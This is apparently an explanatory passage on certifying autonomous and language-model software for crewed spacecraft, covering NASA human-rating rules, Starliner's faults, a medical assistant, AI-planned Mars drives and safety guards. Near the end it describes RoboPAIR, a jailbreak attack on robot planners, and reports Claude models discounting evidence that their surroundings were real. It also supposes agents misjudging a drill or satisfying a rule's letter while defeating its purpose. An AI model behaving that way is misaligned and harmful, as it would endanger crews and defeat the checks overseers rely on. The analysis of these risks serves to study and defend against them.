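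The software keeps a list of facts, each marked true, false or unknown. It marks a fact as true only on the basis of trusted survey data or physical measurements, not the inventory or the planner's output. Before an irreversible action, the software measures every precondition still marked unknown, and it goes ahead only if all the preconditions are marked true. If the measurements are correct, every fact marked true is true, so the robot can't take an irreversible step on a false precondition. This argument holds for any number of preconditions, however bad the planner is.

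Huang and colleagues also ran 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements and 58 runs of the full robot software, and found no hazardous actions. A method that acted on its assumptions took a hazardous action in 7 per cent of the same trials. Since the theorem rules out hazards when the measurements are correct, the trials mainly test whether the program follows the method. The 58 full runs are weak evidence by themselves, because they rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent. The robot also completed 20 of 21 runs with unforeseen or successive faults, while conventional pre-written procedures completed none.

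The proof depends on people correctly listing the irreversible actions and their preconditions. Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if the robot couldn't return to the earlier state using its reversible actions, assuming those work normally. By that test, closing a hatch is reversible, because the robot can open it again. But during an air leak, the pressure difference may hold the hatch shut. Software that classed the action as reversible could close the hatch based on an assumption about where everyone was, without contradicting the theorem.

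### Are they the right rules?

Engineers also make errors when they turn an English requirement into logic. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) collects 116 requirements for space robots and rewrites them using FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English sentences into temporal logic. Many of the original requirements were ambiguous. They often left out timing, which the researchers mostly had to infer from their understanding of the mission.

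Astrobee has a blue light to show the crew when its microphone is on, and the formal requirement is that the light be on whenever the robot is recording audio. A light that never went off would meet this requirement, but the crew couldn't use it to tell whether the robot was recording. Another requirement is meant to keep the SPHERES robots inside a two-metre cube, and it requires each of their three coordinates to be less than 2. If the coordinates can be negative, a robot could leave through the opposite side of the cube without breaking the rule. A model checker could correctly prove that a robot meets either requirement despite these gaps.

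Starting from what could hurt people is probably a better way to find the right rules than starting from existing procedures. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) does this for a robot that helps people dress, deriving formal requirements from a hazard analysis. It also notes that one earlier set of patterns for mobile robots doesn't explicitly include the human member of the team. On a crewed spacecraft, that would leave out the people the rules are meant to protect.

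Webster and colleagues recommend using proofs, detailed simulations and physical trials to check one another. If the proof holds but the real rover fails to film the astronaut, something is missing from the model. If a volunteer keeps overriding a policy that passed every simulated test, the designers should ask what the volunteer knows that they missed before they blame the training.

Checking also has to continue after the rules are approved. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assured Autonomy* that a safety argument is useful only in the context it was made for. For example, a proof that nobody can be trapped behind a hatch may assume that only people can close it. The proof would no longer apply once a robot that could close the hatch came aboard.

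## What must a system pass before it flies with a crew?

Before software can fly aboard a crewed spacecraft, someone in authority has to accept the evidence from proofs or simulations and take responsibility for the remaining risk. NASA does this through human-rating certification, which Bayt describes for missions beyond Earth orbit. The certificate permits a crewed system to fly a defined class of missions within stated limits. NASA modelled this process on the older directive that covers Orion and its rocket.

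An invented case illustrates the process. A company wants software in a lunar habitat to close a motorized hatch without human approval when a module loses air.

### Hazards and software classes

Engineers start by listing the ways the hatch could kill someone. It could close on an astronaut, cut the crew off from their return vehicle, or stay open while the habitat loses air. For each hazard, they record the causes, the controls and the time to effect, which is how long people have before the harm occurs.

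This analysis also determines whether the software is safety-critical. Tashakkor's *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA* lists five roles that each make software safety-critical: contributing to a hazard, controlling one, running a safety-critical function, limiting the damage afterwards, or detecting and correcting a dangerous state. The hatch software has several of these roles. A guard that enforced a safety policy on the hatch would also be safety-critical, because it would control a hazard.

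NASA separately sorts all its software into classes by how the agency uses it, how much people depend on it, its complexity and its cost. On Tashakkor's chart, software in classes A and B must meet all 101 project-level requirements, while class C software must meet 93 and class D software 65. NASA puts human-rated software under the class A rules and adds 14 software-related requirements from its human-rating standard.

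A company can save a lot of work if its software is put in a lower class, so it has a reason to play down the hazards. It can also reach a lower class honestly by making the system less dangerous, as Astrobee's engineers did when they made the robot too light and slow to do catastrophic damage. A hatch that can hold back a module's air pressure can't be made harmless this way.

### Testing the code

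Safety-critical code needs complete coverage by a demanding standard called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Suppose the rule for the hatch is

close = leak AND module empty AND return vehicle on the crew's side.

One test makes all three conditions true, and three more each make a different condition false. This takes four tests, while covering every combination would take eight. A rule that joins n conditions with AND needs n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, so 30 conditions would need 31 tests instead of about a billion.

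Complete test coverage can't reveal a condition that the programmer forgot. If the code left out the condition about the return vehicle, three tests would achieve 100 per cent coverage of the remaining conditions, and the hatch could still cut the crew off from that vehicle. Partly for this reason, NASA recommends that someone other than the developer design and run these tests.

Another rule limits each safety-critical component to a cyclomatic complexity of 15, meaning 15 independent paths through its code. Components the company buys or reuses must pass tests as strict as those for new code. Tashakkor cites Ariane 5, the European rocket that failed on its first flight in 1996 after its builders reused guidance software from an earlier model.

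Projects must develop acceptance tests for any data, rules or code that they load or send up to a spacecraft and that change how its software behaves, and the tests must cover both normal and abnormal situations. This requirement bears directly on safety policies. KAoS lets an operator build a new policy from menus and put it in force at once, which would seem to break the requirement on a crewed ship. Engineers could avoid this by testing a family of policies before the flight, such as no-entry rules for every module at every hour, and letting the crew choose only from that family.

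### When every copy fails together

Extra copies of the hatch software would share any mistake in it. Bayt writes that the "most insidious failure mode" is when every copy hits the same unexpected condition, and gives engineers three ways to deal with it.

The preferred safeguard against a software failure is a backup that fully controls the hazard without the same software, such as a crank that lets an astronaut close the hatch by hand. If the failure would take long enough to cause harm, the company may instead plan to restart or repair the software before anyone is hurt. A two-minute restart is acceptable during a leak that leaves the crew six hours, but not while the hatch is closing on someone's arm. In phases where no recovery would be fast enough, the company can ask NASA to accept the risk, but must explain what it has done to make the failure unlikely.

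### Outside checkers and the crew

People who didn't write the software carry out independent verification. Where NASA requires it, the project has to give them its working materials and respond to their findings. For software in classes A to C, Tashakkor also describes it as best practice for an organisation outside the development team to plan, conduct, witness and approve the formal tests.

Astronauts have to try the system as well. Bayt asks the company to test the controls and displays with people using them, and to explain how the results influenced the design. The company must analyse the errors people might make in every phase of the mission, including while they are responding to a failure. Before the last review, it must show how it validated the workload of the crew and the ground controllers.

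The most useful crew test of the hatch software would probably be an unannounced false leak alarm. Astronauts who know a drill is coming will already be on the correct side of the hatch. A surprise alarm could sound while someone is halfway through, which would test whether the software correctly tracks where people are.

### Who signs, and who can grant an exception

NASA's Associate Administrator, one of the agency's most senior officials, grants the certificate. The head of the exploration directorate requests it and is accountable for the risk. Different people have to agree to exceptions, depending on what the company wants to avoid:

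| Exception | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Less than full coverage of safety-critical code | Technical Authorities |
| A component above the complexity limit | Project manager or a technical authority |
| No failure tolerance for a particular hazard | Programme manager, Technical Authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center |
| A waiver of a human-rating requirement | Head of the exploration directorate, NASA's chiefs of safety, engineering and health, and the director of Johnson Space Center |
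| A waiver of a supporting technical standard | Head of the exploration directorate and the Technical Authorities responsible for that standard |

The director of Johnson Space Center appears twice because that office accepts risk on behalf of the crew. The head of the exploration directorate has a schedule to keep, so the approval process depends on the other signatories being willing to refuse. If the signatories disagree over failure tolerance, they can take the matter to the next level up.

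The certificate covers a design. Before each mission, the programmes, flight operations staff and Technical Authorities also sign a certificate of flight readiness to confirm that the actual ship and flight plan stay within that design's limits. The programme manager must review any earlier anomaly or design change that affects the certificate. If a change substantially increases the crew's risk, NASA must recertify the affected parts.

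Certification suits software that stays the same between flights. An agent that kept learning during a two-year Mars mission would drift from the version NASA had certified, and the next review might be 18 months away. The simplest remedy is to stop the agent learning before certification. Another is to certify a fixed guard around the agent and let the agent change, as long as the safety case depends only on the guard.

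### Does learned software have its own rules?

NASA classifies software by what it does and how much depends on it, and the five safety-critical roles apply regardless of how the software was made. None of the 14 software-related human-rating requirements mentions learned or generative software. NASA may still regulate such software elsewhere, because its programmes, centres and Technical Authorities can all add requirements.

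Tashakkor's chart includes separate requirements for automatically generated code. These could plausibly cover code written by a language model, which people can read and test like any other code. They are harder to apply to a trained neural network. Its program may be a short loop of multiplications, while its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that the program reads in. A few tests could cover every decision in the loop, and its complexity would be far below 15, so the network would pass both the coverage and complexity rules without anyone having learned how it behaves.

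The requirements on behaviour are easier to apply to a neural network. Software must check its inputs and outputs, respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent harm, and be able to put the system into a safe state. A conventional program wrapped around the network could do all of these, so the safety case would again depend mostly on showing that the wrapper works.

Software that only gives advice must also meet requirements for human rating. According to NASA's overview of its crew health standard, these include making decision aids clear and notifying people of the aids' limitations.

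### How the station took on automation gradually

Experiments on the space station show a more cautious way to introduce automation than certifying a finished agent all at once. Frank's project began on the ground, in a mock deep-space habitat with radio delays of up to 300 seconds. Workload generally rose with the delay for both crew and controllers, but planning and fault-finding software reduced it.

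Next, the team put advisory software on the station for the seven-month trial with the water-quality analyser and the laptops. The laptops weren't critical to the station, and the analyser measured the water without controlling its supply. For the analyser, the software monitored 22 data items, could detect 70 faults, and built plans of up to six activities under ten constraints. The software also gave astronauts the schematics, system briefs and displays they needed to do a job that support teams on Earth normally did.

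The equipment rack experiment went a step further because its software issued commands. The script did work normally done by three flight controllers. The team wrote it in a language that already worked with the station's command system and had English-like commands that someone with little programming experience could follow. In the first demonstration, people on the ground started the script. In the second, astronauts started and monitored it at a time flight controllers had chosen. The team was then extending the experiment so that astronauts could also decide when to run it.

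The team introduced few new things at each step, so it would have had a short list of causes to investigate if something had gone wrong. The advisory software made a wide range of judgements but issued no commands. The script issued commands but made almost no judgements, and its task stayed the same when responsibility for starting it moved from the ground to the crew.

It is harder to establish which formal approvals each program needed. The results come from a demonstration. An 88 per cent success rate is respectable for running a water analyser, but it would not justify letting software run the oxygen supply.

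That figure also combines the crew's performance with the software's. Let s be the chance that the advice is right, and c the share of bad advice that the crew catch and correct. If they never reject good advice, the chance that the pair get it right is

s + (1 − s)c.

A result of 0.88 could mean that the software was right 88 per cent of the time and the crew caught none of its mistakes, or that it was right 76 per cent of the time and the crew caught half of them. The first is probably closer, because astronauts tended to follow the recommendations. A better trial would record each astronaut's own decision before showing the advice, and would include some advice that the experimenters knew to be wrong.

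Because of this tendency, bad advice about a failing oxygen generator could contribute to a hazard almost as directly as a wrong command. NASA should therefore classify such software as safety-critical, even though an astronaut makes the final decision.

The project also tried a fault-finding program on data from Orion's first test flight in 2014, from before launch until after landing. The program could recognise about 3,500 kinds of failure, and flight controllers judged that it would help them respond faster once they had trained with it. Running new software on real data without letting it affect anything is an easy way to find out how often it raises false alarms, but this kind of test can't show what happens once people act on the software's output.

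### Starliner's clock

Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on its first flight to orbit on 20 December 2019, with no crew. The rocket left the capsule just short of a stable orbit, which the capsule was supposed to reach by firing its own engines soon afterwards. Its mission timer was wrong by about 11 hours, so the software acted as if the flight had reached a different stage and didn't start the burn on time. It also fired the small thrusters repeatedly to hold the capsule's direction very precisely, which used up propellant.

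Radio trouble delayed the commands controllers sent to correct this. The controllers got the capsule into a safe orbit, but it no longer had enough propellant to reach the space station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

Starliner was meant to set its timer from the rocket's clock during the final countdown. The software read the clock too early and got the wrong time. The code that chose the next manoeuvre then worked as its programmers intended, but it relied on that wrong time.

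While the capsule was still in orbit, engineers searched its software for other mistakes and found one in the instructions for discarding the service module, the section that holds most of the thrusters. The software assigned the thruster valves incorrectly for that manoeuvre, so the discarded section could have turned back and struck the capsule. The engineers sent up a correction a few hours before the landing.

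Both errors survived because Boeing tested the mission in pieces. Its joint test with the rocket's software stopped when the capsule separated, before the burn that was missed in flight. Engineers would have seen the fault if the test had continued through that burn. They tested the software for discarding the service module with an emulator instead of the real thruster controller. In terms of contracts, the orbit software assumed that the timer was right, and nobody had checked that the launch software guaranteed it. More thorough tests of either one alone could easily have missed this.

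A joint review by NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations, many about testing and simulation. Boeing committed to testing the whole mission before each flight, from before launch to the end, using as much real flight hardware as possible. It also flew a second uncrewed test, which reached the station in May 2022.

NASA officials pointed out at the time that an astronaut aboard the first flight might have noticed the missed burn and started it by hand. That is a fair argument for having a crew able to take over, but it does little to justify testing less before they board, because the valve error would have become apparent only after the two sections had separated, with very little time to react.

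Better software testing didn't solve Starliner's other problems, such as the thruster trouble on its crewed test in 2024. NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists the capsule as still uncertified after three flight tests, each of which added to a significant number of unexpected issues. SpaceX, which NASA hired at the same time for the same job, had its Crew Dragon certified in 2020 and has since flown 12 crewed missions to the station.

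### Lunar landers and "test like you fly"

The Starliner flight illustrates why NASA has a principle called "test like you fly", which means that a test should match the real mission as closely as possible. Bayt lists it among the practices NASA expects for highly reliable systems. In March 2026, the Inspector General found that NASA's plans for its lunar landers fall short of the principle.

SpaceX and Blue Origin must each land on the Moon without a crew before they carry astronauts there. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, the landers on these flights don't have to include life support or airlocks, and SpaceX's Starship can leave out the elevator that will carry astronauts 115 feet down to the surface. NASA's original contract let SpaceX fly a "skeleton" version that wouldn't lift off again after landing. NASA later required Starship to lift off and fire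 its engines, though not to reach orbit. Blue Origin's test of its Blue Moon lander includes reaching orbit. NASA doesn't require either company to demonstrate the whole return trip, including docking with the ship that takes the crew home.

Some of these omissions matter more than others. Engineers can run an elevator on a tilted platform on Earth and blow imitation Moon dust through an air filter, although the auditors thought the lunar surface would test both better. The difference in weight is harder to make up for. A lander without its crew equipment is lighter, so it needs less propellant, and SpaceX can fly the test with fewer refuelling flights. If the test lander were 10 per cent lighter at touchdown, the same thrust would also slow it 11 per cent harder, so the automatic landing software would be tested on a lander that handles differently from the crewed one.

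NASA told the auditors that leaving out life support was a careful choice based on risk, cost and schedule. Its officials also say the programme follows "test like you fly", according to Gizmodo's *Musk and Bezos Moon Landers Could Leave Artemis Astronauts Stranded*. NASA and the auditors may partly disagree about how closely a test flight must match the real mission. The auditors made five recommendations, but none was to put the missing equipment on the test flights. Only two concerned safety: the review of Crew Dragon's waiver, and an update, which NASA agreed to make, to the analyses of how a crew could survive an accident.

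Spaceflight Now gives the threshold for losing a crew during lunar operations on the first landings as about one in 40. By the formula used earlier for test landings, NASA would need about 120 missions without a loss to show with 95 per cent confidence, from flights alone, that it meets this threshold. NASA therefore has to calculate the risk from models, and Bayt explains that one of the main purposes of a flight test is to check those models. Equipment that stays on Earth provides no data for this check.

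NASA changed its flight plan on 27 February, after the auditors finished their work but before they published it. An addendum to the audit acknowledges the change but doesn't assess its effects on cost, schedule or engineering, according to isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. Under the new plan, the Artemis III test in Earth orbit will carry four astronauts, according to NASA (2026). Wall (2026) reported in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that NASA hadn't announced a firm launch date by late October.

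The flight will fill part of the gap, because it will test docking with people aboard, which neither uncrewed demonstration has to include. But it won't test docking after an ascent from the Moon, when the lander might have dust in its seals and one engine performing badly. In May, three months after the change of plan, NASA OIG still saw gaps in the testing. Where no test flight covers something, the companies will have to show at the last review before certification how their safety analyses make up for the missing test, and the officials who sign will have to decide whether to believe them.

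## Can such rules bind agents built on language models?

An official who certifies a conventional planner can read the constraints that engineers wrote for it. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, contains no such list of constraints. If an astronaut tells an agent built on one to prepare the cabin for an ultrasound scan, the model writes its own plan, perhaps to find the probe, clear a table and dim the lights. Other software then turns the plan into commands.

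### What changes when the agent reads English

Earlier goal-driven software for spacecraft was hard to apply because people had to build its ontology by hand. In the undergraduate thesis *LLMSat*, Maranto (2024) tried a language model instead, because it picks up a rough picture of the world from its training text. The model controlled a probe to Saturn's moon Enceladus in a spaceflight game. Its planning got worse as the missions grew more complex, but better instructions helped, as did carefully choosing how much authority it had over the probe.

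Without the ontology, a guard like the one in KAoS lacks the terms it needs to check an action. Engineers can restore them by letting the agent act only through a fixed set of commands. This makes each command known in advance, but not the agent's plans, since 40 commands allow 40¹⁰, or about 10 quadrillion, possible plans of ten steps. If the agent may also write and run its own code, even its individual actions cannot all be listed in advance.

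Conventional planners and language models can both produce more plans than anyone could read, but a conventional planner's program discards any plan that breaks a constraint. A language model has no such step. It processes a constraint in its instructions like any other text, so the constraint makes forbidden plans less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The agent may also give two astronauts different plans if they phrase the same request differently. Even the same words can produce different plans on different days, because most models choose their words partly at random. Instructions and information reach the model in the same form, so if an old maintenance note mentions bypassing an interlock before cleaning, the agent could include that step in a cleaning plan.

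All this makes test results harder to rely on. Suppose an agent handles 300 test requests without a failure, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of requests like those. If the crew phrase one request in five in ways that the testers never tried, the tests set no limit on failures among those. The most that engineers could promise for all requests together is a failure rate below

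0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208,

or about 21 per cent. The true rate is probably much lower, since language models usually cope well with new phrasing, but the 300 tests provide no evidence of that.

### NASA's medical assistant

The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant advises the astronaut who serves as the crew's doctor. *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as several language models with separate jobs, such as nurse, laboratory technician and manager. The first prototype depended on remote computers. Red Hat, which backs the software that runs the models, describes a newer version that handles text and images without a link to Earth. NASA has been testing it on the ground-based twin of a computer aboard the space station.

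Tarre (2026) reported in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* that the assistant was still in testing in June 2026, and that NASA's leaders had yet to see a demonstration and decide on further use. Ejenta, a company that worked on the prototype, writes in *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* that NASA doesn't use it for operational decisions and isn't developing flight software. In a demonstration at Johnson Space Center, the assistant guided a stand-in medical officer through a simulated case of flank pain, including an ultrasound scan for a kidney stone.

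The published scores come from an exam like those medical students take, in which examiners mark how the candidate handles a staged case. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) ... Tool* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) reports 74 per cent for flank pain, 80 for ear pain and 88 for an ankle injury. A volunteer played the medical officer, and three doctors, one of them also an astronaut, marked the performance. Garcia and colleagues, at the same conference, reported a range of 77 to 88 per cent. According to Nelson and colleagues' abstract, the assistant sometimes had trouble with complex cases and scored better on diagnosis than on treatment. Weak treatment advice matters a lot on a ship far from any pharmacist.

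A score of 74 per cent is a share of the available marks, not the chance of a correct diagnosis. An assistant could lose the other 26 per cent on small omissions or on the one cause that would kill the patient. Three cases are also very few. Nelson and colleagues point to strong agreement among the markers, with correlations from 0.74 to nearly 1, but a correlation only shows that their scores rose and fell together, so one doctor could have marked every answer far more harshly than the others.

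The scores also come from an older assistant, which Nelson and colleagues tested with Llama 3.1. Garcia and colleagues have since switched from a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to a different one with 24 billion, so that the assistant fits on a portable computer. They found that models of modest size gave accurate, concise answers without inventing facts. This is encouraging, but a crew would want the exam repeated on the exact model used on their flight.

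Changing a model's prompt, the text that tells it how to behave, can matter as much as changing the model. Nelson and colleagues included "Prompt is EVERYthing" among the lessons they drew. NASA already requires acceptance tests for data that change how a spacecraft's software behaves, and new prompts and revised reference material should count as such data. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) describes plans to connect the assistant to UpToDate, a medical reference whose advice changes as the evidence does.

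NASA and Google are now extending this work to a robot that would move equipment and organise tools. If an astronaut had back pain that suggested kidney stones, it could fetch and prepare the ultrasound machine. The human medical officer would still interpret the images and choose the treatment, according to ICT&health's *NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions* (2026). *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an 85 per cent success rate and takes it as a sign that the project is at an early stage. If that is the rate for single tasks, the robot would complete five in a row only 44 per cent of the time. Limits on speed and force would suit this robot as well as any other, because they don't depend on why it is moving.

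### A rover route on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had planned using the images and data that human planners use. According to NASA, Claude identified boulder fields, sand ripples and other features in orbital images, then set waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions.

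According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. The model then built the route from ten-metre segments, revised its own draft and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Three kinds of check limited the model's control of the rover. Engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that the model hadn't seen showed the sand ripples beside one narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. The team also ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 variables before sending anything. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that, on Mars, the rover's own navigation software still chose its path between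 waypoints.

NASA says the model created the route without input from human planners, which does not rule out people correcting it afterwards. The review was valuable mainly because the engineers had pictures that the model lacked. A simulation built only from the model's map would have had the same gaps as the route.

Two corrected drives are good evidence that an untrusted planner can save people work, and JPL's engineers expect it to halve their planning time. The drives are much weaker evidence of what the model would do alone. The rover had no crew aboard and could wait while people on Earth checked the plan. During an air leak on a crewed ship, only the automatic checks would be fast enough.

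### Rules inside the model and rules outside it

Developers can put a safety rule into a model by training it to behave safely or by adding the rule to its instructions. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes an example of training, a robot model that Google calls its safest. It reports significant gains on tests of how well the model follows safety instructions and detects people nearby.

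Unlike a guard, a language model can often make sense of an order to be careful. If a robot has to carry a container past a sleeping astronaut, the model may plan a detour even though no rule mentions sleep. It can also read the reason for a flight rule and extend the rule to a case its authors never considered. But the same ability lets it reason its way to an exception they would have rejected.

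| | In the model's training | In its instructions | Enforced outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a forbidden action | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | Blocks the command |
| Situations nobody foresaw | Often covers them | Often covers them | Covers them only if a written limit applies |
| A misleading request | Can weaken the rule | Can weaken the rule | Has no effect if the guard reads the command itself |
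| What engineers can prove | Very little | Very little | That no command breaks the rule, if the guard's facts are right |

Blocking works only if the guard checks the command itself, as runtime assurance does, because a model might describe opening a valve as "inspecting" it.

Enforcing rules from outside the model is much less effective for advice than for actions. A guard on the valves can't stop a medical assistant from recommending the wrong drug. Engineers could add a conventional program that checks each recommended dose against a table of safe doses and the patient's weight and allergies. It would catch a tenfold overdose, but not a safe dose of a drug that doesn't treat the illness.

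### What guardrail experiments found

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, a safety layer for robots that plan with a language model. A separate, trusted language model turns general safety rules into temporal logic constraints for the robot's current surroundings. A conventional program then checks the plan against these constraints and, if necessary, repairs it with as few changes as possible.

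On a spacecraft, the general rule might be to keep escape routes clear. If the robot's map showed that a certain hatch led to the return vehicle, the trusted model could write

always not (container at hatch).

If the planner then proposed to put a container down there while it opened a locker, the program would look for a similar plan that left the container somewhere else.

The researchers tested RoboGuard against RoboPAIR, an automated attack that searches for wording that gets a robot's planner to do something harmful, and against variants aimed at RoboGuard itself. Some of the experiments used a real robot. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reports that RoboGuard cut the rate of unsafe executions from over 90 per cent to under 2.5 per cent.

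The 90 per cent figure shows that the planner's own training and instructions did little against a determined attack. Astronauts have no reason to trick their own robot, so their requests should produce far fewer unsafe plans. But 2.5 per cent is still a lot for those that do arise. If each unsafe plan had that chance of getting through, the probability that at least one had done so would pass one half after 28 of them.

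RoboGuard's logic can guarantee only that a plan satisfies the constraints. If the trusted model did not account for the hatch, or the map labelled it as a cupboard, the program would enforce the wrong constraints. Keeping the user's request away from the trusted model protects it from misleading wording, but errors in the map can still affect it.

The survey also describes SAFER, in which a second language model adds safety checks independently of the planner's context and another scores the plans. This approach is easy to apply to rules that are hard to write in logic, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, just as copies of a program do. Other researchers calculate in advance which states keep a robot safe and reject any plan that would take it out of those states. This applies the idea behind runtime assurance to whole plans.

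Huang and colleagues' lunar repair robot also has an untrusted AI planner, but it relies less on a model's judgement than RoboGuard does because it measures the preconditions of every irreversible action. Measuring preconditions is probably better for hatches and valves, where engineers can list the dangerous actions. RoboGuard's approach is more useful for a robot that carries things around a crowded cabin, where the dangerous arrangements are too varied to list.

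### When the agent misreads its situation

Many safety rules depend on circumstances that an agent may misjudge. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined cases in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation but had access to real systems. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

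Spacecraft crews hold drills, so an agent could mistake a real emergency for an exercise. Suppose its instructions forbid it to vent a module, except in an exercise where the valves are simulated. The crew announce a drill in the morning, and a real alarm sounds in the afternoon. If the agent still treats everything as part of the drill, it could vent a real module. More alarms might not change its plan, because it could explain each one as an attempt to make the drill realistic.

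A safer design doesn't rely on the agent to judge whether it is in a drill. A physical switch could disconnect it from the real valves during a drill and connect it to simulated ones. The guard on the real valves would enforce the same ban at all times, whatever the agent took the situation to be. Conventional software can misread its situation too, as Nauka's did, so the precaution is worth taking for any agent. A language model could also argue persuasively for its misreading, and a tired astronaut may accept the argument.

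A rule might also let software close a hatch if the module is empty, or act without approval if the crew are unconscious or Earth is out of contact. Each of these conditions gives the agent more freedom, so the guard should check them using instruments the agent can't alter. The agent's own judgment could still make a rule stricter. If the agent concluded from a voice in a video feed that somebody was in the module, it could refuse to close the hatch even though the sensors showed nobody there. The refusal could be a mistake, which would be dangerous during a leak, so an astronaut should be able to overrule it.

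Sensors cannot establish some conditions, such as whether an astronaut meant an order as a joke or is too confused to give one. When a dangerous action depends on such a condition, engineers can require a second person to confirm it, or leave the exception out of the rule.

### Advice or authority

Delay is the most obvious reason to give these agents more authority. The need is greater still if the patient is the medical officer, as Ejenta points out. An invented case shows what waiting can cost. A treatment works if it is the right one and starts at once, but its chance of working falls by one percentage point for each minute of delay. Doctors on Earth choose correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the onboard assistant 80 per cent. Following the assistant immediately gives an 80 per cent chance of success. Waiting 44 minutes for Earth gives

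0.98 × (1 − 0.44) = 0.55.

Waiting for an answer from Earth is better only if it comes within about 18 minutes, so a crew should ask Earth when near the Moon but not when at Mars at its greatest distance.

This is a good argument for making the decision aboard, but the software doesn't have to make it. An astronaut can read the software's advice and give the injection, or reject the advice if it looks wrong. Garcia and colleagues take this view in their scale of crew autonomy. At the far end of the scale, mission control can't advise at all because of a communications blackout, so the medical officer decides independently and takes responsibility. "Autonomy" here means the astronaut's independence from Earth.

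Software needs authority when the crew can't act because they are unconscious, too few or too slow. It may also do some jobs better than they can. In 2024 Maranto's model struggled with complex missions in a game, and by the end of 2025 a language model was planning real drives on Mars. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but such models have improved very quickly. In NASA's account of the drives, JPL's Matt Wallace imagines intelligent systems on Earth and aboard rovers, helicopters and other surface equipment. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, suggests that an assistant could one day monitor astronauts' life support. The failure of pre-written procedures in Huang and colleagues' trials suggests that refusing such agents any authority could also lead to deaths.

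The case for limiting AI to giving advice rests partly on its present ability. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI isn't yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknowns of spaceflight and keep travellers safe. That may soon change if AI keeps improving at its current pace. A more lasting objection is that a more capable planner isn't necessarily easier to certify. It will make fewer mistakes, but engineers still can't prove which ones remain, and it may be better at finding plans that satisfy the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose.

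Limiting the software to advice isn't fully safe either, because astronauts tend to follow what it recommends. An assistant that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous when it is wrong than one that is right 80% of the time, because the crew will have stopped checking its advice. Displaying the evidence before the recommendation would help.

Engineers could give a language-model agent authority in stages. It could begin by fetching equipment, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, and later adjust the cabin temperature within a narrow range. Engineers could decide on each step much as Astrobee's designers did, by working out the worst plan the external limits would allow and whether the crew could survive it.
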